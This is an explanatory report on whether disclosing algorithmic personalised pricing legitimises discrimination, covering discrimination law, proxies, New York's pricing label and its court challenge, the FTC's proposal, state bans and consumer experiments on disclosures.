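# Does disclosing differential treatment make an AI system's discrimination legitimate?

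## What are differential treatment, discrimination and disclosure?

Differential treatment means giving people different prices, offers or decisions based on what the decision-maker knows or infers about them. Cinemas do this when they sell cheaper tickets to children, and lenders do it when they charge riskier borrowers higher interest rates. Businesses and public bodies now leave some of this sorting to AI systems, which can draw on large amounts of data about each person. New laws require some of them to disclose it. Since November 2025, most companies that use personal data to set prices in New York have had to tell customers so (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect*, 2025). Whether disclosure makes the treatment legitimate depends on what the business discloses and on what "legitimate" means.

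### One subscription at two prices

Suppose an AI system sells grocery delivery subscriptions. Every subscriber gets the same service, but some see $10 a month and others see $14. A segmentation rule assigns each customer one of these prices, and it comes in three versions.

- Version A uses age. Customers aged 60 or over pay $14, and younger customers pay $10.
- Version B uses postcode. Customers in a postcode without a supermarket pay $14, and all others pay $10.
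- Version C uses past purchases. Customers who order every week pay $14, and customers who have not ordered for a month pay $10.

The firm can hide or announce any of the three. Its staff may have written the rule, or a model may have learned it from sales records without anyone at the firm choosing age or postcode as the deciding factor.

All three versions are forms of personalised pricing, which means setting a person's price from that person's data. Dynamic pricing instead follows supply and demand. If the subscription cost everyone $14 in a busy week and $10 in a quiet one, two people ordering at the same moment would pay the same.

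### Why sellers segment their customers

A seller usually earns less from a single price than from two. Suppose, ignoring costs, that a seller can charge only $10 or $14. Of 100 possible customers, 60 would pay $14, while the other 40 would pay $10 but not $14. A single price of $14 brings in $840 and a single price of $10 brings in $1,000, so the seller would choose $10. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can charge each a different price and earn $1,240. The extra $240 comes entirely from the 60 people who now pay $4 more.

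With a different mix of customers, segmentation can help some of them. If 80 people would pay $14 and 20 would pay at most $10, the firm's most profitable single price is $14, and those 20 don't buy. With two prices, the firm earns $1,320 instead of $1,120, the 20 get their groceries delivered for $10, and nobody pays more than before.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, list three conditions for charging customers different prices: the seller can distinguish customers, it has enough market power to charge more than the cost of supplying one more unit, and customers cannot easily resell to each other, as with a subscription tied to a home address. They report that economists generally view the practice favourably because it helps sellers recover fixed costs and can make a product affordable for people with less money. They also point out that dividing customers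 into finer segments tends to move value from customers to sellers, because sellers can set each price closer to the most that each person would pay. For instance, a seller that gives all students a discount can charge some of them more once it learns which ones live in expensive neighbourhoods.

Retailers already have the data to divide customers into narrow segments. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, describes segments as broad as "seniors" and as narrow as new parents above a certain income who buy groceries online every month. The data include purchases, abandoned shopping carts, location and device type, some of which come from data brokers and partner companies. According to Spivack, personalisation most often takes the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programmes, so many customers encounter it as a lower price.

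A rule can also burden people the seller didn't mean to single out. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe how the office supplier Staples charged less online to visitors who had a competing shop within 20 miles. This made commercial sense, since few people will drive an hour to save a few dollars, but customers with lower incomes paid more on average. Version B of the subscription works in much the same way.

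### When differential treatment is discrimination

The word "discrimination" has a neutral sense and a critical one. In the neutral sense, to discriminate is to differentiate, and *Wrongful Discrimination* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2025) holds that there is nothing wrongful in that. Differentiating between people because they belong to different socially salient groups is a narrower practice, and many instances of it are wrongful. Socially salient groups, such as races, sexes and religions, shape how people deal with one another across many parts of life.

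The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from a similarly neutral definition, on which an act discriminates against someone if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. This definition doesn't imply wrongdoing, though the word usually does in ordinary speech. If version A were reversed, so that customers over 60 paid $10 and younger ones paid $14, it would be the kind of senior discount that shops have offered for decades. It would still use the same trait and the same $4 gap, but by this definition it would discriminate against the younger customers. We would need a further argument to show whether either rule wrongs anyone.

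Version C is a harder case for the definition. If discrimination can be based on any trait, the firm discriminates against weekly shoppers, but if the trait has to be socially salient, this is only differential treatment.

Discrimination laws decide this by listing protected traits, and different laws list different traits. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), often called the Race Equality Directive, covers racial and ethnic origin and applies to goods and services offered to the public. It does not cover age, so version A falls outside it, although other laws may apply.

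Version A is explicit discrimination in any legal system that protects age, because its rule names a protected trait. EU law calls this direct discrimination. Under the directive, it occurs when someone treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A version of the subscription that set prices by ethnicity would fit that definition.

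Version B names no protected trait, but it may still amount to impact-based discrimination. Suppose 80% of the firm's Black customers and 30% of its white customers live in postcodes without a supermarket. Black customers then pay $13.20 on average and white customers pay $11.20, although the system has no record of anyone's race. Under EU law, an apparently neutral criterion that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The $2 gap alone therefore doesn't settle whether the pricing is indirect discrimination. The firm has part of a justification if deliveries to those postcodes cost it $4 more, and a weaker one if it charges more only because the people there have nowhere else to shop.

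The corresponding terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley explain both for readers in machine learning. Disparate treatment includes both explicit discrimination and the deliberate use of a stand-in, such as a literacy test meant to keep a racial group from voting. If the firm chose its postcodes in order to charge Black customers more, version B would be disparate treatment even though the rule mentions only postcodes. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. Lipton and colleagues caution that unequal outcomes do not always indicate unlawful discrimination.

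### Proxies

A proxy is a factor that carries information about a protected trait because the two are correlated. In the example above, postcode is an imperfect proxy for race, since 20% of Black customers pay $10 and 30% of white customers pay $14. Purchases can also be proxies for age. A customer who regularly buys reading glasses and denture cleaner is probably older, and a model that learned version C from enough shopping baskets could reproduce much of version A without receiving a date of birth. Spivack therefore warns retailers that leaving protected traits out of the input data does not guarantee equitable outcomes.

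Lipton and colleagues consider the limiting case, in which a protected trait *z* can be calculated exactly from *x*, everything else the system knows about a person, so that *z* = *g*(*x*). They show that for any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) that uses the trait, a second rule, *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), gives each person the same price as the first without taking the trait as an input. They think the second rule should be no less legally suspect than the first. They regard an exact match as unlikely in practice but partial matches as common.

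Philosophers disagree about how to classify a perfect proxy. A rule that uses one does not refer to the trait, which counts against calling it direct discrimination, but it sorts people exactly as a direct rule would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proposal by Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen to put such cases in a separate category, neither direct nor indirect.

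### Four kinds of disclosure

"Disclosing" the $14 price could mean at least four things. Given the invented figures above, the firm in version B could print any of these sentences beside the price.

| Kind of disclosure | Sentence beside the $14 price |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of use: an algorithm or personal data played a part | "We set this price with an algorithm that uses your personal data." |
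| Disclosure of the rule: which factors matter, and in which direction | "Customers in postcodes without a supermarket pay $14; all others pay $10." |
| Disclosure of effects: how outcomes differ between groups | "On average, our Black customers pay $13.20 and our white customers pay $11.20." |
| Individual reasons: what produced this person's outcome | "You pay $14 because our records show no supermarket in your postcode." |

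The disclosure of use would have the same wording under versions A, B and C. A customer who sees it learns that some personal data affected the price, but cannot tell whether the data concerned age, address or shopping habits, or whether $14 is the high price or the low one.

Disclosing the rule answers those questions. For version A, it also exposes the explicit discrimination, because the disclosure has to mention age. For version B, it exposes much less, because a reader would have to know who lives in which postcode to suspect a racial gap. Disclosing the effects reveals that gap but not its cause. The same disclosure would be true if the firm had used race itself and produced the same averages.

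Individual reasons are most useful for catching mistakes. A customer who lives next door to a supermarket can see that the firm's records are wrong and complain. The *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, points out that US credit law already works this way. A company that charges someone more because of a credit report must notify that person and give the specific basis. But customers could each receive an accurate reason without any of them learning how Black and white customers fare as groups.

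Actual notices can fall between these kinds. The FTC gives an example of a notice that would probably suffice, which says that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases at the same retailer through the same account. If this notice were used with version C, customers would learn more than from a bare disclosure of use, because it identifies the data and the purpose. They would not learn that ordering every week raises the price, so the notice does not disclose the rule. By contrast, the FTC considers that telling a customer only that a price is "specially selected" would likely mislead.

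### Four meanings of "legitimate"

Someone who asks whether the $14 price is legitimate may be asking whether the firm deceives its customers. Under US consumer law, a firm deceives customers if what it says, does or leaves out would probably give reasonable people a false belief about something that affects their choices. The FTC argues that shoppers reasonably expect a listed price to be the same for everyone, so a firm can deceive them by not disclosing that the price is personalised.

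Another concern is whether the person can avoid the higher price by changing whatever triggers it, buying elsewhere or doing without. Under the US legal test, a practice is "unfair" only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The Federal Reserve's *Federal Trade Commission Act Section 5*, a guide for bank examiners, treats the tests for unfairness and deception as independent, so a practice can fail one and pass the other.

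"Legitimate" can also mean lawful under discrimination law, which depends on protected traits, disadvantage and justification. Or it can mean morally fair, which is a broader idea than the opposite of "unfair" in consumer law. According to Lippert-Rasmussen, philosophers explain why discrimination is morally wrong mainly by appealing to harm, disrespect or unequal social relations.

Whether a firm discloses differential treatment, whether a customer can avoid it, and whether it is discrimination are separate questions. If the only delivery service in a town announces version A in large type, it has not deceived a housebound customer of 80, but she cannot change her age and has no other seller. If five rivals offered her deliveries at $10, she could avoid the surcharge, but the firm would still set its price by her age, and a court could still examine that under a law that protects age. The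 Race Equality Directive's definitions of discrimination do not mention whether the seller was open about the rule or whether the customer could have shopped elsewhere.

If the purchases in version C reveal nothing about any protected trait, discrimination law barely applies. But if the firm calls $14 a "loyalty price", it deceives the weekly shoppers, who will take it for a discount. A firm that secretly gave the $10 price to poor households might be treating them fairly while misleading everyone who assumed that all customers paid the same.

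Fairness is the hardest of the four to settle through disclosure. The FTC's examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise legal concerns include a ride-hailing company that charges more for a trip to hospital because data suggest that the passenger has a life-threatening emergency. A clear notice beside the fare would end the deception, but the passenger would still be in no position to shop around, and many people would object to the fare even more if they saw the reason for it. The FTC declines for now to take a position on whether some personalised pricing remains unfair, in the consumer-law sense, even after full disclosure.

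## What must businesses disclose about personalised prices, and what is banned?

New York was the first US state to require a notice beside personalised prices. Businesses have had to display it since November 2025, but by June 2026 the state's legislature had voted to drop the notice and ban personalised pricing. The FTC has proposed letting businesses keep personalised prices if they explain them in more detail than New York requires.

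### New York's one-sentence label

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, signed in May 2025, covers businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set a price. The official text, *Section 349-A Pricing* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires them to put this sentence beside the price whenever they advertise, display or offer it: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". An average consumer must be able to see and understand the label easily.

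The definitions are broad. An algorithm is any automated computation that follows a set of rules, so a few lines of code that send out coupons count, as does a trained model. Personal data means any data that someone could reasonably link, even indirectly, to a particular consumer or device. All three versions of the grocery subscription would probably need the label, because age, postcode and past purchases are data about the customer. The label would appear beside both the $10 and $14 prices, since the algorithm used personal data to set them.

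The Act exempts insurers and many financial institutions. Taxi and ride-hailing companies may use a passenger's location without a label if they use it only to calculate the fare from mileage and trip time. A business also needs no label when it offers an existing subscriber a personalised price below the one in their contract. If the grocery firm offered $12 to a subscriber whose contract price is $14, it would not need the label.

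Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. She must first send the business a letter that identifies the violation and sets a deadline for correcting it. If the violation continues after the deadline, she can ask a court for an injunction and a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, without proving that anyone suffered harm. The National Retail Federation (NRF), a trade association, calculates in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that showing a single product to 1,000 customers without the label could cost a retailer $1 million. That figure assumes the retailer ignored the letter.

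A similar duty has applied in the European Union since May 2022. The Consumer Rights Directive requires traders who sell online or otherwise at a distance to tell consumers, before they commit to buy, if automated decision-making has personalised the price. The directive does not prescribe the wording. As in New York, traders must disclose that the price is personalised but need not reveal which data raised or lowered it. The duty does not cover ordinary dynamic pricing.

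### The label and discrimination law

The enacted section of the New York Act does not forbid businesses to set prices using data about protected traits, although two law firms, Wilson Sonsini in *New York Requires Disclosures for Personalized Pricing* (2025) and Akerman in *Leisure Law Insider* (2025), told their clients that the Act does. The mistake probably comes from an earlier draft, because the Business Council of New York State, in *S.3008/A.3008, Part X*, objected to a limit of this kind in the budget proposal that led to the Act. In December 2025, lawmakers were still considering a separate bill against algorithmic price discrimination by characteristics such as race and age, according to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025).

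The Act's last sentence, which matters more for legitimacy, preserves any other civil or criminal liability a business may have, so a firm cannot defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to the label. The NRF even argues in its complaint that New York did not need the Act because the state's Civil Rights Law already prohibits discriminatory pricing and other statutes prohibit price gouging and unfair business practices.

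The label would not help a customer bring such a claim either. A 70-year-old who pays $14 under version A would not learn from the label that the firm had used her age. She would still have to compare her price with younger customers' prices or persuade the firm to tell her.

### The First Amendment challenge

The NRF sued the Attorney General on 2 July 2025, six days before the Act was due to take effect, and she agreed not to enforce it while the trial court considered the case. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The retailers argued that the label would force them to endorse the government's opinion that algorithmic pricing is dangerous, which they reject.

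The NRF's complaint describes much more benign uses of personal data than the ones that worry lawmakers. A shop with too many pairs of one shoe might offer a discount to customers who had put it in their online basket but not bought it. A bookshop might search its sales records for readers of political thrillers and offer them a bundle of new ones. The NRF predicted that many customers who saw the label would wrongly conclude that the retailer had used sensitive information, such as race or credit score, to raise the price.

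Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces his reasoning at length. He relied on the lenient *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case, which US courts apply to laws requiring sellers to disclose facts about their own goods or services. Courts uphold such a law if the required statement is purely factual and uncontroversial, and the law reasonably relates to a legitimate state interest and does not unduly burden the seller.

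Rakoff found the label factual because a business only has to print it when it is true. The NRF relied on an earlier case in which another court rejected a warning that a weedkiller ingredient was "known" to cause cancer. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and ordinary readers would not have realised that "known" had a special legal meaning. Rakoff saw no word in the New York label that would mislead readers in the same way, and he called the NRF's predictions about how customers would react "entirely speculative".

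He also found the label uncontroversial. A retailer that states it uses algorithmic pricing takes no side in the argument over whether the practice is good, and it remains free to tell customers that the practice is beneficial. It was enough that the label would inform consumers about how a merchant had set a price, including that other people might see a different one, so the state did not have to show that existing price displays were deceptive.

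Rakoff decided the case before trial, so neither side had to prove how shoppers read the label. His ruling allows New York to require the label, but it takes experiments to find out whether customers notice or use such a label.

### The arguments on appeal

The NRF appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) sets out the retailers' main arguments and answers them. The NRF now accepts that the label is "literally true" but says it misleads by implication, because customers might infer that the retailer had calculated the most they would pay, or had looked at their medical records or Social Security numbers. The NRF argues that Rakoff should not have chosen the lenient test before hearing evidence, because the complaint alleged that the label causes confusion. It also says this test applies only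 to laws that correct deceptive advertising.

The Attorney General replies that nobody would think a shop had used medical records to price grilling tools. Her brief notes that the label "says nothing about how any algorithm calculated the set price". Retailers who fear a misunderstanding can add their own explanation. She argues that the Second Circuit has applied the lenient test to many disclosures meant only to inform, such as calorie counts on menus. She adds that the label does prevent some deception, because without it customers may assume that everyone sees the same price.

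Under this defence, the label is easier to uphold in court partly because its wording contains so little information. For the same reason, it is less useful to customers, who cannot tell a shoe discount from a surcharge on people who seem desperate. The retailers complain that this vagueness harms honest sellers. It also helps sellers with something to hide, since their label looks the same as everyone else's.

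Outside groups have backed both sides. The business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026), calls the label "large and ominous" and says the state never showed that the advertisements caused public harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) filed a brief for the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending on its case page, *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025).

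### What the FTC would add

A firm could comply fully with the New York Act and still fall short of what the FTC proposed on 19 August 2026. New York's label discloses that a price is personalised, but the FTC also wants firms to disclose the basis for the personalisation and the types of data behind it, all clearly and conspicuously.

The FTC would apply this wherever customers reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, which in its view includes shop shelves and ordinary retail websites. Insurance and credit are different because a company needs to know something about a person's risk before quoting a price, and other laws already govern the reasons it must give. Prices may also vary with local supply and demand, since those changes affect everyone in the same market.

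A retailer may deceive customers by implying that a personalised price is the general one, or by staying silent when customers reasonably believe that it is. Under the FTC's test, the missing information must also matter to customers' choices. The agency argues that it does, because a customer who knew could browse privately, go to a shop with uniform prices or decide not to buy. Retailers may also deceive people who know that a price is personal but misunderstand why. A customer has no reason to look elsewhere if she thinks her price is a reward for past purchases, when the retailer has raised it after estimating her disposable income.

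On unfairness, the FTC argues that the extra money a customer pays may be a substantial injury. Customers may be unable to avoid this injury if the retailer conceals the personalisation, since they cannot change the behaviour that triggers the higher price, correct a mistake in their data or stop the retailer collecting that data. Some benefits might outweigh the injury, but the FTC observes that a business can deliver them without hiding the personalisation.

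In footnote 20, the FTC declines to say whether fully disclosed pricing can still be unfair. Most of the unfairness argument before that footnote depends on concealment, which full disclosure would remove. The FTC leaves open the harder question of whether a fully informed customer can do anything about the price.

Besides the emergency ride to hospital, the FTC lists other undisclosed prices that would raise concerns, and they show how much the answer could vary:

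- A grocery chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show that several children live in the household.
- A food delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home to buy food.
- A hotel charges more to a guest whose data suggest that she is travelling to a funeral.
- A ride-hailing company charges more to a user who has none of its competitors' apps.
- A shop charges more for a security camera because court records show that the customer was recently the victim of a crime.

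A parent who read the reason for the milk price could often buy milk somewhere else, and the ride-hailing customer could install another app. The same notice would help the person who cannot leave home much less, and the passenger in an emergency hardly at all. The company charges these two customers more because it expects them to have no good alternative. If its data are right, the people who pay the most are least able to act on the disclosure.

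Another weakness of the FTC's approach is that its main argument about deception depends on what customers reasonably expect, and expectations change. If personalised prices became as familiar in supermarkets as they are in insurance, a supermarket that didn't disclose them would mislead fewer people, but the prices would be no fairer.

The FTC's statement is a proposal, and its examples are for discussion rather than rulings. By its own terms, it does not bind the agency or the public, so the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company broke an existing law. The agency is also still gathering facts, and in October 2026 it ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and some workers' pay, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

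### From labels to bans

The FTC says Congress has not given it the power to prohibit personalised pricing outright. State and city lawmakers have that power, and several have used it against what they usually call "surveillance pricing". The table draws on Smalley's account, Wilson Sonsini's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026) and ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026).

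| Place | What the measure covers | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food retailers and third-party delivery services | Enacted |
| Connecticut | A prohibition similar to Maryland's, plus a duty to disclose personalised pricing | Enacted |
| New Jersey | Companies that use personal data to set what customers pay | Signed on 23 July 2026 |
| Seattle | A ban similar to New York City's | Signed in October 2026 |
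| New York State | Businesses that use personal data to generate individual prices | Passed in June 2026; unsigned on 13 November |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses, online and in shops | Passed by the City Council on 12 November 2026 |

New York State's proposed One Fair Price Act would replace the disclosure label with a ban. According to Wilson Sonsini, businesses could no longer use data such as purchase history, browsing history, real-time location or income to set a price for an individual, or collect and share personal data for that purpose. Penalties would rise to $5,000 for a first violation and up to $20,000 for each later one, or the profit from the violation if that is larger. An early version would have let customers sue, but legislators removed that right during negotiations.

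Dynamic pricing would remain legal if it did not depend on personal data. Companies that use it would have to disclose that they do, how often prices may change and what conditions affect them. Customers would then learn more about a price that rises for everyone on a busy evening than they learn from the present label about a price aimed at one person.

Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on the bill. According to Smalley, its supporters fear she might sign it but weaken it, because New York governors can obtain changes to bills the legislature has already passed. If she signs it unchanged, the label will disappear, and the appeals court may have little left to decide.

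The New York City Council passed its own ban by 44 votes to 5. The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation.

### What the bans leave alone

New York's state bill allows loyalty programmes, coupons and standard promotions for groups such as veterans and seniors. The city's measure also exempts "bona fide discounts and rewards that are legitimate and transparent", according to a council press release that Smalley quotes. To qualify for the city's exemption, a discount must therefore be genuine and legitimate as well as openly disclosed.

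These exemptions could matter a great deal, because a seller can often present a surcharge on one group as a discount for another. Version C charges weekly shoppers $14 and people who have stopped ordering $10, and its use of purchase history makes it an obvious target for the state bill. But the firm could instead announce a standard price of $14 and email a $4 coupon to anyone who has not ordered for a month, and everyone would pay the same as before. If "bona fide" means only that the standard price is real and that some people pay it, the coupon qualifies for an exemption. A stricter reading could exclude the coupon, but might also exclude the shoe discount in the NRF's complaint.

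The exemption for seniors shows that a ban on personalised pricing can still allow differential treatment, even when it is explicitly based on a protected trait. A shop could still charge people over 60 less if other laws allowed it. A grocery chain could also set higher shelf prices for all customers at its branches in mostly Black neighbourhoods, without using anyone's personal data. Discrimination law and the chain's reasons would determine whether that was impact-based discrimination.

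### The case for disclosure and the case for bans

The Attorney General and the FTC both defend disclosure as a way for consumers to protect themselves. The Attorney General argues in her brief that the label helps people identify and avoid the harms of personalised pricing. The FTC adds that informed customers can correct false data or change their habits. Neither says that disclosure is better than a ban. The Attorney General was defending the law the legislature had passed, and the FTC was working within the powers Congress had given it.

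Retailers offer the strongest argument for requiring disclosure without banning the practice, although they oppose the New York label too. They say that personal data let them offer lower prices to the customers most likely to want them, and that automated pricing helps small businesses reduce their costs. On this view, a ban would take away bargains to prevent abuses that other laws already cover. A disclosure rule lets customers keep the bargains, or shop elsewhere if they dislike the practice.

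Supporters of bans think personalised pricing is wrong whether or not customers know about it. EPIC argues in *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) that it makes life less affordable, harms privacy, exploits people when they are most vulnerable and can discriminate by traits such as race. Kim (2026) reports in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, called it an "insidious and predatory corporate practice". The council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home.

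George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that consumers find it "viscerally offensive" to have companies size them up. Shoppers used to be more or less anonymous when a shop set its prices, which gave them an advantage in the bargain. They can learn from a label that they have lost this advantage, but the label doesn't restore it. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports argued that a ban would spare eight million New Yorkers from guessing whether their searches had affected a price. A sufficiently detailed disclosure could also do that, so her argument is a stronger objection to New York's vague label than to disclosure in general.

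Whether the claim about affordability holds depends on the mix of customers. In the grocery example, a ban would save 60 customers $4 each if the other 40 would pay at most $10. If only 20 would pay at most $10, a ban would leave them without deliveries and save nobody anything. The FTC reads the limited research as showing that personalised pricing tends to raise profits and help some consumers at the expense of others, but that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods grow more sophisticated.

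### How much personalised pricing is there?

Lawmakers are acting without knowing how common personalised pricing is. The FTC says that nobody understands its extent well, and Smalley notes that many people suspect grocery shops, airlines and ride-hailing companies of it, although public evidence is limited. In one documented case, Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by Californian prosecutors, who had accused it of showing app users higher prices inside a shop than in the car park.

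Price tests at Instacart, a grocery delivery company, are harder to classify. The Attorney General's brief cites *Same Cart, Different Price*, a study by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports, in which people shopping for the same groceries at the same time saw different prices. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random and had not used shoppers' personal data. A difference between two people's prices does not show whether a seller used their personal data, because random and personalised pricing can both produce it.

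If the prices were random, the tests were not personalised pricing. New York's label would not apply, because it would falsely state that the algorithm had used personal data, and a ban limited to the use of such data would not cover the tests either. Shoppers might still feel misled, because they would have expected to pay the same as anyone else buying the same groceries from the same shop at that moment. The FTC's argument about deception is based on that expectation.

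## Do people notice disclosures and act on them?

A disclosure helps a shopper only if she notices it, understands what it means for her price, acts on it and ends up better off. Some people drop out at each step. If 40 of every 100 shoppers noticed a label, 20 understood it and 10 went elsewhere as a result, at most 10 would end up better off, and fewer if some of them didn't find a lower price. The FTC's claim that informed customers can avoid higher prices depends on all four steps. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time. Disclosure has had the most effect in experiments where participants could hardly avoid reading it.

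### Who opens the small print

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) used browsing records to measure how often people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, a disclosure that was one click away. The final version, from 2014, covers 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the agreement, and most of those who opened it read only a small portion.

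The study tested the "informed minority" argument, which economists and lawyers often use against regulating contract terms. According to this argument, most buyers don't need to read the terms, because if enough buyers read them and walk away from bad ones, a seller will improve the terms for everybody to keep those customers. In one numerical example from the literature, this required a third of buyers to be informed. In their 2009 version, Bakos and colleagues estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support. They concluded that the company would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to offer the term, and that this would probably still be true if ten times as many people read it.

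Personalised pricing further weakens the argument, which depends on sellers being unable to tell readers from non-readers and having to treat them alike. A seller with enough data can offer $10 to people who compare prices and charge everyone else $14, so careful shoppers no longer protect careless ones. The FTC lists a person's likelihood of comparison shopping among the things businesses may infer from personal data.

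New York's label has to appear beside the price, whereas a licence sits behind a link, so more people should at least see the label. But *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, a later study of 47,399 households that visited 81 software retailers, found that people were only about 0.36% more likely to view a licence when it was more prominent. The few who read one were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were more one-sided.

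### Shopping with a label in Dublin and Santiago

The closest test of a label like New York's took place several years before the state adopted one. Julienne, Barjaková and colleagues ran the experiment for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and reported it in *Online disclosures fail to make consumers aware of personalised pricing* (2021). They recruited representative samples of 210 adults in Dublin in October 2019 and 210 in Santiago, Chile, in March 2020.

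Participants first did a task that revealed personal information related to what they might be willing to pay. They then made a series of purchases, some of them real, from two online retailers that sold equivalent items in separate browser tabs. One retailer personalised some of its prices, so an item could cost more or less there than at the other.

A third of the participants saw repeated notices in that retailer's tab that the retailer had used their personal data to calculate the prices. The wording was close to New York's. Another third saw the same notices with an added warning that their prices might be higher or lower than other people's. The rest saw no notice.

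When asked afterwards, between 6% and 38% of participants in Dublin recalled a notice, depending on which notice they had seen and how strictly the researchers defined recall. In Santiago the range was 4% to 15%. Most participants never realised while shopping that some prices were personalised, and the notices made almost no difference to how many did.

The notices had no effect on what people bought either. On items with a personalised increase, participants paid on average 2% more than the equivalent item cost in the other tab. Those who had seen a notice were no better at avoiding the increases or finding the discounts.

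In one respect, the experiment was an easier test of the labels than real shopping usually is, because a rival with equivalent goods was one click away. But only about 70 people in each city saw each version of the notice, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. The OECD, in *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*, says only that the results "cannot confirm a significant effect" on purchasing. The sums were also modest. An overpayment of 2% on a $10 grocery subscription is 20 cents. People might look harder if they knew they could save $4, but neither notice gave the size of the difference.

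Many people can evidently overlook repeated notices about a practice they object to. The participants overwhelmingly rated personalised pricing as unfair, even in scenarios where it gave the customer a discount. Two-thirds of those in Dublin and just over half in Santiago thought it should not be allowed.

### How wording changes the response

People who notice a label may still misjudge what it means for them. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (Bó, Chen and Hakimov, 2024) cites a 2018 European Commission survey in which 44% of consumers said they knew about personalised pricing and understood how it works. A similar share believed personalised pricing got them discounts and the best available price. Some were no doubt right, but a shopper who believes this could read "your personal data" on a label as good news when she is paying the higher price.

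A seller can encourage the same belief through its choice of words. In a Dutch experiment, 426 university students imagined booking a hotel online for a local festival. Four groups first read a notice that the site used their behaviour to set their price. The notice described that price as higher than other people's for one group, lower for another, either higher or lower for a third, and "appropriate" for the fourth. A fifth group read no notice.

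On average, students who read a notice were slightly more inclined to book than those who did not. The increase came from two wordings, one calling the student's price "appropriate" and the other saying it was lower. Students who read either of these were more inclined to book than students who read that their price was higher or who read no notice. In a follow-up with 186 Americans, calling the price "appropriate" had about the same effect as saying that everyone paid the same price. But a seller could easily consider a high price appropriate.

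The experiment measured stated intentions about an imaginary hotel, and the overall effect was small. Still, it shows a weakness in rules that let sellers write their own notices, as EU law does. A seller could comply with a notice that attracts more customers. New York avoids this by prescribing the exact sentence, and the FTC tries to avoid it by objecting to vague praise such as "specially selected".

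Customers tend to react less favourably when a notice names the personal data behind a price. *That is (Data) Exploitation!* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2025) compared a bare notice that AI had set the price with an explanation of which personal data, such as search history or age, it had used. Across five studies with 1,675 participants, who had an incentive to answer truthfully, the explanation made people less willing to buy.

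The participants reacted this way because they felt that the firm was exploiting their data. Blösser and Weihrauch tested and ruled out another explanation, that people suspected an intention to discriminate. A drop in sales after a firm discloses its data is therefore poor evidence that customers have recognised discrimination, since they may just dislike having a company study them.

### Could a notice frighten people away from bargains?

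The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, treats this kind of reaction as the main drawback of disclosure. In CCIA's *The FTC’s Personalized Pricing Disclosures Would Cost Consumers Their Discounts* (2026), chief economist Trevor Wagener imagines a diner that has to print a warning beside its senior discount that it adjusted the price after analysing how income and shopping behaviour change with age. Wagener argues that the warning would scare many older customers into paying more.

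Wagener expects poorer households to lose the most, because targeted discounts tend to reach people who wouldn't buy at the full price. Wagener cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which more than 60% of customers received personalised prices below the seller's best single price, and work by Kim, Barasz and John in which people's intent to buy fell by about a quarter when they learned that an offer was based on their browsing at another site.

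Wagener infers from that last figure that around one in four consumers would reject a discount to their own detriment, but this doesn't follow. Purchase intent can fall by a quarter without a quarter of all customers turning down a lower price, because many people would not have bought the product anyway and others may have a similar offer elsewhere. A warning also won't deter shoppers who don't notice it, and in Dublin and Santiago the notices had no detectable effect on whether people took the personalised discounts.

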